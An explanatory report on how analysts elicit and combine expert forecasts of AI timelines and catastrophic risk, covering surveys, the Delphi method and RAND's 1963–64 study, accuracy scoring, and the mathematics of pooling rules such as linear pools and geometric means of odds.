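# Methods for combining expert judgement on AI timelines and risks

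## What experts are asked about AI, and what it means to combine their answers

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject to put numbers on their uncertainty about it. Analysts use it when nobody can measure something directly. On artificial intelligence, they mostly ask when machines will reach some stated level of ability and how likely those machines are to cause a catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers on such questions go back to at least 2009, and some panels now include economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and people with a record of good forecasting. Their answers differ widely, so analysts have to choose how to combine them. Two reasonable methods can produce different headline numbers from the same answers, and can differ considerably in how they treat the few people who disagree with the rest.

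### Three forms of answer

Some questions fix a date and ask for a probability. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel on AI, asked how likely it was that most of its panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert answer (the middle one when ranked) was 80%.

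Other questions fix the probability and ask for a year. In a 2012–2013 survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents by what year they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents could also answer "never". The median year for 50% was 2040.

Both forms of answer are points on the same curve, which rises over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the pooled forecast from a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers both ways, as a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 or a 34% chance by 2050. Some forecasts are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, but only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. Multiplying that 50% by the 80% above gives roughly a 40% chance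 by 2050, though medians need not multiply exactly. The unconditional 50% date is therefore some years later than 2050.

Questions about harm often need more than a yes or no, so panellists can spread probability over several levels of severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to distribute 100 percentage points over five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For the risk that AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities, the experts put an average of 21.5 points on catastrophic harm over five years, assuming no new safeguards.

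The most quoted question about AI risk sets no deadline, so a forecast that the event will happen can come true but can never be shown to have failed. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them how likely it is that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly lasting and severe way. The median answer in its latest survey, from December 2024, was 10%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

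### Why ask experts at all

Nobody can estimate the probability of AGI by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because AGI has never arrived. Some AI risks do have precedents. Saeri and colleagues give cybercrime as an example, and contrast it with AI systems that pursue unintended goals or an extreme concentration of power, for which there is no historical rate to base an estimate on.

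People also disagree about what they are forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the policy institute RAND, drafted largely by language models and then checked by researchers. It lists eight definitions of AGI or closely related concepts, ranging from a system that does most economically valuable work to one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is forecasting when a capability will exist and the second is forecasting its consequences.

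Calculating AI timelines still requires expert judgement. Some models project timelines from trends in computing power, but they need inputs such as the computational capacity of the human brain, and estimates of that capacity span orders of magnitude. Choosing an estimate is also an expert judgement, though a less visible one.

Experts in AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Most early predictions were informal and aimed at vague targets, so they are weak evidence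 about how well the same people could forecast with a careful procedure, which the methods below attempt to provide.

### Ways of combining the answers

The simplest method is to survey experts once, separately, and combine their answers with a formula such as an average. Grace and colleagues, for example, collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, and took the mean of the curves. Other pooling rules can give different results from the same answers.

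The Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of RAND invented in the 1950s, lets experts communicate without meeting. They answer anonymously in two or more rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons. *The Delphi method*, in the OTexts forecasting textbook, explains that anonymity is meant to guard against seniority, personality and social pressure. The organisers usually still average the final answers with equal weights.

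Discussion-based protocols let panellists talk to each other. OTexts describes one called "estimate-talk-estimate", in which experts interact between rounds but may still submit their numbers anonymously. Discussion clears up misunderstandings faster, but the loudest person may sway the rest. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi with a single round of discussion.

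In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities and update them as news arrives, and a formula combines their latest probabilities. The platform Metaculus works roughly this way. A prediction market uses a price instead of a formula. When a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens trades at 30 cents, the market's probability is about 30%. Sarma and colleagues point out that markets have a drawback for AI timelines, because a bet on a distant event ties up the bettor's money until the question resolves.

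In performance weighting, the analyst first asks the experts questions with known answers, then gives more weight to those who score well instead of weighting everyone equally. Analysts can add this step to a survey, a Delphi panel or a poll.

Each method of combining expert answers produces a number that describes the group but may not match any member's view. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and a tenth puts it at 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14%, which none of the ten believes. Outliers had the same effect on dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 but very late answers pulled the mean to 2081.

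A larger sample measures experts' average opinion more precisely, but it does not show that they agree or that the average is right. Grace and colleagues reported a narrower margin of error for their 2023 forecast than for their 2022 one, which they attribute to the larger survey. The respondents did not agree with each other any more than before. Saeri and colleagues say that their own averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

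### Accuracy, and what stands in for it

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

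Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they actually believe. If eight of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 80% each time averages 0.16, while one who said 60% or 100% each time averages 0.20.

Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, while one who always knows whether it will rain scores zero.

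Neither measure applies yet to a forecast about 2050, most obviously because the outcome is unknown. Waiting will be of limited help because calibration can only be measured over many outcomes. AGI arrives once or not at all, so even a thousand experts who answer the same question will share a single outcome. Questions that have already resolved provide little evidence of who forecasts well. The researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a 1.2% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2025. It did not arrive, so their Brier score on that question is about 0.0001, but somebody who had said 10% would have scored 0.01, which is also excellent. A forecast that something will happen by 2050 can also come true early but cannot fail early, so anyone who scores only resolved questions will overrate the people who expected AGI soon.

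The most direct substitute researchers use is a short-range question on the same subject. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI system would solve in 2026. The median expert said 14%, and expected 33% only by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts clearly underestimated progress on this test, but it is much less clear what their error implies for a forecast about 2050, since someone can make that mistake and still be right about the obstacles between good test results and a machine that does every job.

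Another substitute is a record on related questions. The case for superforecasters rests on this, because they are selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, often on geopolitics, but their skill may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Todd is a commentator who was also assessing his own forecasts, and the comparison covers only a short period for one technology. Still, the result is consistent with the doubt Sarma and colleagues raise, that AI researchers have expertise in the field and superforecasters in forecasting, and no evidence yet settles how to weight their forecasts for AGI.

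Checking forecasts for coherence doesn't require knowing the outcomes. A person who gives an event a 30% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050 has made a mistake whatever happens. Groups can be incoherent too. In 2023, respondents who were asked how likely human-level machines were by fixed years gave even odds of their arriving within 34 years, while those who were asked when fixed probabilities would be reached gave even odds within 17 years. Failing a coherence check shows that something is wrong, but passing one is only weak evidence of accuracy, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong by decades.

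### What it can mean to represent a minority

How a method treats experts whose answers are far from the centre of the panel matters more when accuracy is so hard to establish, because nobody can yet say that those experts are wrong. "Representing" them can mean three different things.

Combining experts' answers can mean taking a mean, which changes when any one answer changes, or a median, which may not. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares with those of a lecture audience. The mean was higher because some experts gave high answers. If everyone above the median had doubled their estimate, the median would still have been 5%. OTexts warns organisers that extreme values "can distort the final forecast". That is sound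 advice if an extreme answer is a slip or a misreading, but if it comes from someone who knows something the others do not, calling it a distortion assumes that it is wrong.

Combining experts' answers can also mean sharing their reasons with the rest of the panel. Dissenters can't explain their views to the other experts in a one-off survey, but they can in a Delphi panel if the organisers pass on arguments along with statistics. OTexts suggests that the facilitator draw attention to answers outside the middle half of the range and the justifications for them. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts histograms of the panel's ratings together with the written comments, both summarised and in the original words.

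It can also mean that their position appears in the published report. For the December 2024 survey, Portfolio.hu reports the average, but also that 51% of respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median alone would not show that a quarter of respondents thought the risk was that high. Saeri and colleagues published full distributions for severity, and report that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to assign to catastrophe.

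A method can let dissenting answers affect the combined estimate, show them to readers, or share the reasoning behind them with the other experts, and it can do any one of these without the others. A mean published alone reflects the dissenters' answers but does not show them to readers. A survey that reports the median beside a full histogram shows every answer, but how far the dissenters are from the centre does not affect the median. A Delphi panel may circulate a dissenter's argument to every member, change no minds, and publish a median that shows neither the argument nor that anyone dissented.

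## The Delphi method and its first forecasts of machine intelligence

Dissenters' influence in a Delphi panel depends on which of their reasons the organisers pass on, how the organisers word the questions, and whether the same people are still answering at the end. RAND's long-range forecast of 1963–64 is useful for studying these details because its organisers reprinted their questionnaires, published results from successive rounds and criticised their own work. It also includes an early panel forecast of an intelligent machine, for a date that passed long ago.

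### How the procedure works

In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) presented the method as a remedy for the faults of committees. Psychologists had found that a group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that influence over a group did not correlate significantly with competence on the problem. Committees also produce much irrelevant or repeated material, which he called noise, and their members feel pressure to compromise.

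The organisers of a Delphi choose a panel of people who know the subject and question each of them separately. In the first questionnaire, they may ask for numbers straight away, such as the year by which a technology will exist, or they may ask which events are worth forecasting. Once they have numbers, they summarise them, usually as a median and two quartiles. A quarter of the answers lie below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one, so the range between them, called the quartile range, covers the middle half of the answers.

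All panellists see this summary in the next questionnaire and may revise their answers. Those whose answers are far from the median, for instance outside the quartile range, must also justify them. The organisers circulate a summary of the justifications, collect and circulate counter-arguments, and then ask for new estimates.

The people running a Delphi study need a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds beforehand, stop when the answers no longer change much, or drop each question once its answers meet a criterion for consensus. They then report a statistic for the group. Dalkey wrote that the median had proved the most useful of those tried so far. He regarded a spread of opinion in the last round as normal.

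Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of whoever dominates the discussion. Controlled feedback is meant to keep out noise, since panellists communicate only through the organisers. Repeating the questions lets panellists correct oversights, and because they answer privately, they can change their minds without backing down in public. Reporting a median reduces the pressure to compromise, because panellists do not have to agree on one answer.

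Some pressure remains, because panellists can see where the majority stands. Dalkey identified three causes of convergence: social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information gained from the feedback. He could not yet say how much each contributed. The proportions matter because panellists who change their estimates only when outnumbered make the panel look more certain without adding to its knowledge.

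The written reasons can be useful even when the numbers are doubtful, because experts who have to defend a number reveal the informal model behind it. Dalkey and Helmer published an earlier application of the method, an exercise on strategic bombing, in 1963. According to Dalkey, one of its most valuable by-products was the skeleton of a model, which analysts later worked out in detail.

### Two forecasts followed through the rounds

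Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for the 1963–64 study, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

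In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They condensed the suggestions into 49 items. In the second questionnaire, panellists divided their probability for each item among a series of time periods. The organisers used these answers to work out the year when each person's cumulative probability reached 50%.

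The organisers decided that the panel already agreed reasonably well on ten of the items. One was reliable weather forecasting, with a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988. In the third questionnaire, they stated the consensus on it ("not within 5 but within 35 years") and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. Of the other 39 items, they kept 17 that they thought deserved more work. They gave no numerical criterion for consensus, so they used their own judgement to decide which disagreements the panel went on discussing.

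Two of the items they kept were chemical control of hereditary defects and the widespread use of drugs that change personality. The table gives the median year for a 50% chance, with the quartiles in brackets.

| Questionnaire | Control of hereditary defects | Personality-control drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
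| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The quartile range for hereditary defects shrank from 51 years to 20. For the drugs it shrank from 66 years to 20, and the median moved 67 years earlier. Gordon and Helmer warned against taking these shifts as evidence that the experts had persuaded each other, because they had changed the questions and the panel had also changed.

Some questions became more specific between rounds. "Chemical control over heredity" became control over hereditary defects, and finally the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of controlling some of them. A question about the popular use of drugs became, by the last round, one about the socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs other than alcohol. Gordon and Helmer guessed that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and were even less sure whether it had moved the medians.

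Turnover on the science panel was large. Its members returned 15, 11, 18 and 23 questionnaires in the four rounds. The median of 2050 comes from the second round, which at most 11 of the 23 people who answered the last round can have answered. Only 8% of everyone who served on the panel answered all four rounds, and 47% answered just one. A difference between two rounds can therefore come from a change in who answered as easily as from people changing their minds.

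In the fourth questionnaire, the organisers printed the majority's date for each item beside a minority's reasons for disagreeing. The majority expected control of hereditary defects by 2000. The minority thought it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to intervene during embryonic development, when they cannot reach the foetus, and so would first need a way to grow embryos outside the womb. The minority expected the drugs to take 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and a hostile public reaction would cause delays. In the next set of answers, the median for hereditary defects did not change, and the median for the drugs moved further from the minority's view.

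The majority did well on hereditary defects. In 2000 a French team reported that it had treated infants with a severe inherited immune deficiency by adding a working gene to cells from their bone marrow. Some of the children later developed leukaemia, but the question concerned only feasibility. The minority had assumed that treatment must take place before birth, which was not true for this disease. The forecast about drugs is harder to score. Doctors were prescribing tranquillisers to millions of people by 1983, but it is debatable whether those change "personality characteristics", as the final wording required.

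In the four panels that mostly forecast dates, the final quartile range for repeated questions was typically five-eighths as wide as the original one. This figure probably overstates how well the method produces convergence, because the organisers dropped some questions they thought unimportant after the first answers diverged widely, and nobody knows whether those answers would have converged. Some disagreements remained after the last round. For example, the automation panel's quartiles for direct links between brains and computers were 1985 and 2600.

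### The automation panel's intelligent machine

The forecast closest to today's questions about AI was originally worded "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The upper quartile of the automation panel's answers was "never". The organisers replaced the question with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they explained that they meant "comprehend" only in a behavioural sense, as the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

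The median for the IQ-test machine was 1995 in the third round, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth it was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. Some of the original disagreement had surely been about what "most significant intelligence" meant. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, describes a useful forecast as one that separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Clearer wording removes some of the avoidable uncertainty. But a machine can pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth, so the 1990 date does not answer the panel's original question.

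The forecast was badly wrong even for the narrower question. No machine in 1990 could read and work through a general IQ test in English, let alone score above 150. General programs that can read and answer such questions arrived with the large language models of the 2020s, about three decades later than forecast.

The panel's answers also got worse between the last two rounds. In the third, a quarter of the answers were 2025 or later, which now looks much better than the median. In the fourth, the upper quartile fell to 2000. The last questionnaire described the majority as expecting the machine eventually, but not for at least 20 years. It also described a minority who expected it sooner because they thought problems such as general pattern recognition would be solved by then, but it included no argument from the people who expected a much longer wait. This imbalance may have helped move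 the panel towards earlier dates, though the clarified wording and the increase in responses from 15 to 19 could also explain the shift.

The panel also agreed unusually closely on when the IQ-test machine would arrive. Gordon and Helmer found that the quartile range was, on average, about as wide as the number of years to the median forecast date. If the median was *x* years away, the quartiles tended to be about two-thirds of *x* and five-thirds of *x* years away. In 1964 the median forecast for the IQ-test machine was 26 years away, but the quartile range was only 16 years wide. Anyone who took close agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted this forecast more than most.

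Several panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for 50% confidence. Applying that ratio to the IQ-test machine gives 90% confidence by about 2011. This is a rough check on one item, but it suggests that the panel's error was larger than its stated uncertainty would normally have allowed.

The panels expected machine translation even sooner. The charts list events in order of their median dates, and the automation panel's chart has a grammatically correct translator between developments expected in 1974 and 1979. The science panel expected automatic translators between 1971 and 1975. In 1966, an official American committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and fluent translation of everyday text became widely available only in the 2010s. The automation panel also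 expected the automation of office work and services to displace a quarter of the workforce before the end of the 1970s, which did not happen.

Nobody ran a comparison group, so these misses do not show that the same experts would have forecast better alone than with the Delphi method. The errors were also not all in the same direction as those about computers. The population panel, which had little reason to be overly enthusiastic about new technology, forecast about 5.1 billion people in 2000, but the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

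### What the organisers thought had gone wrong

Gordon and Helmer addressed the complaint that reporting a median is unfair to the "far-out predictor", who may turn out to be right. They replied that the method in principle rejects an extreme opinion only if its holder fails to justify it to the others. They admitted they had not followed this principle closely enough, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let other panellists criticise them, even if it took another round. They might then have kept some items they had rejected early.

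Another problem is that the published summary presents median dates as plain predictions in its chapters on the worlds of 1984 and 2000. Someone who read only those chapters would not learn that the experts disagreed, although the charts show some of the disagreement by giving quartiles as well as medians. In the chapter on 2000, automation has advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". In the chapter on 1984, the use of personality-control drugs is widespread and accepted, but a quarter of the final answers put this in 2000 or later.

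Gordon and Helmer reported the disagreement about unemployment better, giving both positions and the size of the minority. A third of the automation panel expected social upheaval, while the majority thought that suitable countermeasures would prevent severe disruption.

The organisers also regretted the two-month gaps between rounds, which probably led some panellists to drop out and gave opinions time to change for unrelated reasons. Many questions were ambiguous. Experts also had to answer questions outside their own specialities, so less informed guesses diluted the best answers. The organisers suggested letting panellists rate their own competence on each question, but did not know how best to use the ratings.

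A panellist objected that publishing a forecast may change the outcome, which seems to leave the forecaster with no stable probability to report. Gordon and Helmer answered by defining *f(x)* as the probability that an event will happen after the public hears that its probability is *x*. If the announcement has no effect, *f(x)* is the same for every *x*. If the forecast tends to fulfil itself, *f(x)* rises with *x*, and if it tends to defeat itself, *f(x)* falls as *x* rises.

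Let *f(x)* be the real probability of an event after a forecaster announces a probability of *x*. As long as *f* has no sudden jumps, *f(x) = x* for at least one value, and a forecaster who announces that value is still right afterwards. Suppose that announcing a 10% chance of war makes governments complacent and raises the real chance to 30%, while announcing 40% alarms them and lowers it to 15%. Some number between 10% and 40% then remains correct once it is public. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when it affects the outcome, but panellists may still skew their answers to influence policy, which Gordon and Helmer accepted as a real danger.

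### AI researchers are asked directly

Within a decade, forecasters were putting such questions to AI researchers themselves. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) used the Delphi method to survey experts in the field and presented their paper, *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The paper also contains a table that appears to come from a simpler exercise, a 1972 poll reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie.

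The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that their estimates of the time until machines reached human-level intelligence were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual takeover by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

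Michie described the method only briefly, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, so we cannot tell how representative the 67 respondents were. They could not compare reasons or find out that they had read a question differently. But no later round drew them towards the centre, and the published answers still show three camps on the date and a large minority worried about takeover. Those who answered "20 years" had been proved wrong by 1992. By 2022, the 50 years had passed and no machine matched people in all areas, so those who had chosen the longest option were closest to the truth.

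## The mathematics of pooling and of repeated revision

Anyone who combines several probabilities into one has to decide how far a single unusual answer can move the result. When experts answer only once, as in the poll that Michie reported, the formula determines this. In a Delphi panel, experts also revise their answers before the organisers combine them, which can shrink or increase a dissenter's influence. Both cases can be described with fairly simple algebra.

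### Four rules and one dissenter

Suppose *n* experts give an event the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The linear pool is their arithmetic mean:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Analysts who trust some experts more than others can replace equal weights with unequal ones that add up to 1. The median of an even number of probabilities is the mean of the middle two.

The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, o = p/(1 − p), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back:

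o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o/(1 + o)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so some writers call this "averaging log odds".

Extremising is an extra step after pooling, in which the analyst raises the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1. With *d* = 1.5, a pooled 80% (odds of 4) becomes 89% (odds of 8), a pooled 20% becomes 11%, and a pooled 50% is unchanged.

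Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The table gives the pooled probability for these answers and for two variations that each change one expert's answer.

| Rule | Original answers | 50% becomes 5% | 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.8% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
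| The same, extremised with *d* = 1.5 | 0.58% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

The expert who says 50% contributes 10 of the 12.8 percentage points in the linear pool. If that expert switches to 5%, the linear pool falls by more than two-thirds, the geometric mean of odds falls by a little under half, and the median does not change.

The last column shows dissent in the other direction, with the most optimistic expert saying one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000. This change lowers the linear pool by about 0.02 percentage points, too little to show in the table, but more than halves the geometric mean of odds. When most answers are small, the linear pool therefore gives a great deal of influence to the most worried expert and almost none to the least worried, while the geometric mean of odds gives influence to both.

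The geometric mean of odds can give too much weight to extreme answers. If one expert answers exactly 0%, the pooled probability is zero, even if the other four say 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, could not use the rule on the AI Impacts data for this reason, because in nearly every year many respondents' fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1. Analysts can avoid the problem by winsorising, which means replacing the most extreme answers with a less extreme limit. But the choice of limit is subjective and affects the result a good deal. In the earlier example, raising the 0.1% answer to 1% lifts the geometric mean of odds from 3.1% to 4.9%.

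### What analysts want from a rule

One way to choose between pooling rules is to list the properties a good rule should have and work out which rules have them. There was already a substantial literature on this by 1986, when Genest and Zidek surveyed it in *Combining Probability Distributions* and included an extensive annotated bibliography. Dietrich and List (2014) set out the main results in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*.

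One desirable property is consistency when events are merged. The pooled chance of rain should not depend on whether the organisers ask about rain, or ask about heavy and light rain separately and add the answers. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, give an example in which the geometric rule fails this test. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan swaps the figures for heavy and light rain, so both give a 50% chance of a dry day. With three outcomes, the geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. The pooled chance of a dry day is then between 51% and 52%. With just two outcomes, rain and no rain, the rule is identical to the geometric mean of odds and gives exactly 50%. The linear pool gives 50% in both cases.

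Saeri and colleagues' panel spread its probability over five levels of severity. If forecasts like these were pooled with the geometric rule, merging two of the milder levels could also change the pooled chance of a catastrophe.

Another desirable property, called external Bayesianity, is that pooling before or after a Bayesian update on shared evidence gives the same result. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Both then see evidence that they agree is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds by four, which raises their probabilities to 31% and 80%. The linear pool of these updated probabilities is 55%, but pooling the original probabilities first, at 30%, and then updating gives 63%. The geometric mean of odds gives 57% in either order.

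Dietrich and List care about the order because, under a rule without this property, someone can change the group's opinion by choosing when to release information. The organisers of a Delphi panel could do this, since they decide what to circulate between rounds.

No reasonable rule is consistent under both merging and updating. If there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pools are the only rules that are consistent under merging and also preserve unanimity, meaning that if all the experts hold identical opinions, the group adopts them. But a linear pool is always consistent under updating only if one expert gets all the weight. An analyst who wants to use more than one person's opinion must therefore give up at least one of these three properties. The geometric mean of odds avoids the conflict on a single yes-or-no question, because there are no outcomes to merge, but the conflict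 returns when questions are linked.

It is debatable how much anyone loses by giving up consistency under updating. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally good judges of horses, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought it very likely that a certain horse had won yesterday, and Fang thought it very unlikely. Once they read that the horse won, it seems right to give Daniel more weight than before, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

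The decision theorist Howard Raiffa proved in 1968 that the linear pool is consistent under updating if each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability that expert gave to the news. In the catastrophe example, suppose the news had an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance if not. The expert at 10% should have given the news a 26% chance, and the expert at 50% should have given it a 50% chance. Their equal weights become 34% and 66%, and the weighted mean of their updated answers is 63%, the same as if the analyst had pooled their original answers and then updated. So an AI panel that keeps equal weights over the years ignores useful evidence about which members expected what has happened since.

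Dietrich and List point out that pooled probabilities may not add up to 100% if experts are given different weights on different questions, for instance according to the self-ratings that Gordon and Helmer suggested. Suppose a security expert puts catastrophe through misuse at 10%, catastrophe through accident at 0%, and no catastrophe at 90%, while a safety engineer says 0%, 10% and 90%. An analyst who uses the security expert's figure for misuse and the engineer's for accidents gets a total of 10% + 10% + 90% = 110%.

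Pooling can also make events dependent when every expert considers them independent. Suppose two experts agree that a catastrophe requires two independent steps, but one gives each step a probability of 10% and the other gives each 50%. The linear pool is 30% for each step, and multiplying these gives 9% for the catastrophe. If each expert multiplies first, they get 1% and 25%, and the average is 13%. Anyone who pools the inputs to a risk model one at a time will meet this discrepancy, and the geometric rule does not avoid it. Dietrich and List doubt that every such independence is worth preserving, since some may be accidental, but a model builder still has to decide whether to pool the steps or the totals.

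Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss reporting a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and find that one such method has all the properties on their list. For the five experts above, the simplest version is the interval from 0.1% to 50%. This shows the full range of their disagreement but gives little help to someone who has to act on one figure.

### How much the experts know in common

An average always falls between the lowest and highest answers, but the right combined answer sometimes lies outside that range. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example, which Elkin and Pettigrew repeat, of a doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging lowers the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague's agreement should raise it.

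Dietrich and List explain cases like this by what information the experts share. If the experts all say 90% based on the same information, the group has no reason to go above 90%. But if each started much lower and reached 90% through evidence that nobody else has, the group has more evidence than any member and should be more than 90% sure. For experts with entirely separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities rather than averaging them.

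If experts all start at 50% on a yes-or-no question and then collect independent evidence, multiplying their odds, without taking a root, combines that evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which two such experts each arrive at 25%. Each then has odds of 1 to 3, so their combined odds are 1 to 9, and the right answer is 10%.

This calculation differs from the geometric mean of odds only in the root. Setting *d* to 1 treats the experts as having all their information in common, while setting it to *n* treats them as having no evidence in common. Real panels fall in between, because AI researchers have read many of the same papers but have also worked on different systems. If each extra forecast adds less information than the one before, the extremising factor that does best in the worst case is about 1.73 for a large panel. Only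 tests on real forecasts can establish how much extremising improves accuracy.

The right adjustment also depends on the experts' starting point. In the LessWrong essay's example, if the two experts had started at 10% instead of 50%, their answers of 25% would both reflect evidence for the event, and the right combined answer would be 50%. Extremising away from 50%, as is usual, would lower the figure when it should rise. This problem is serious for catastrophe forecasts. If the five experts' geometric mean of 3.1% is extremised with *d* = 1.5 from a starting point of 50%, the result is about 0.6%. If the experts had all started at 1%, extremising away from that figure by the same factor gives 5.4%. Analysts have no base rate for AI catastrophe with which to choose the starting point.

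In some cases, no formula that uses only the experts' probabilities can reliably give the right answer. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each. The first player looks at their card and privately tells an analyst that there is a 50% chance the third player has the king. The second player says the same. Neither of them can be holding the king, so the third player must have it, but no average of 50% and 50% is 100%. The first two players could have worked this out immediately by comparing their reasons.

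Delphi rounds that circulate arguments have the same advantage, and they also change which formula is appropriate. As panellists learn each other's evidence, their answers depend increasingly on shared information, so the case for extremising gets weaker.

### The dispute over averaging odds

Forecasters disagree about which rule to use by default. *Aggregating forecasts*, another LessWrong post, argues for the geometric mean of odds on theoretical grounds, mainly its consistency under updating, and on its performance in tests.

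Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also argue that the linear pool discards information. Adamczewski compares two experts who say 1% and 10% with two who say 0.1% and 10%. The linear pool falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one expert's estimate is ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. If the expert who says 0.1% has good grounds for it, the linear pool loses most of what that expert knows.

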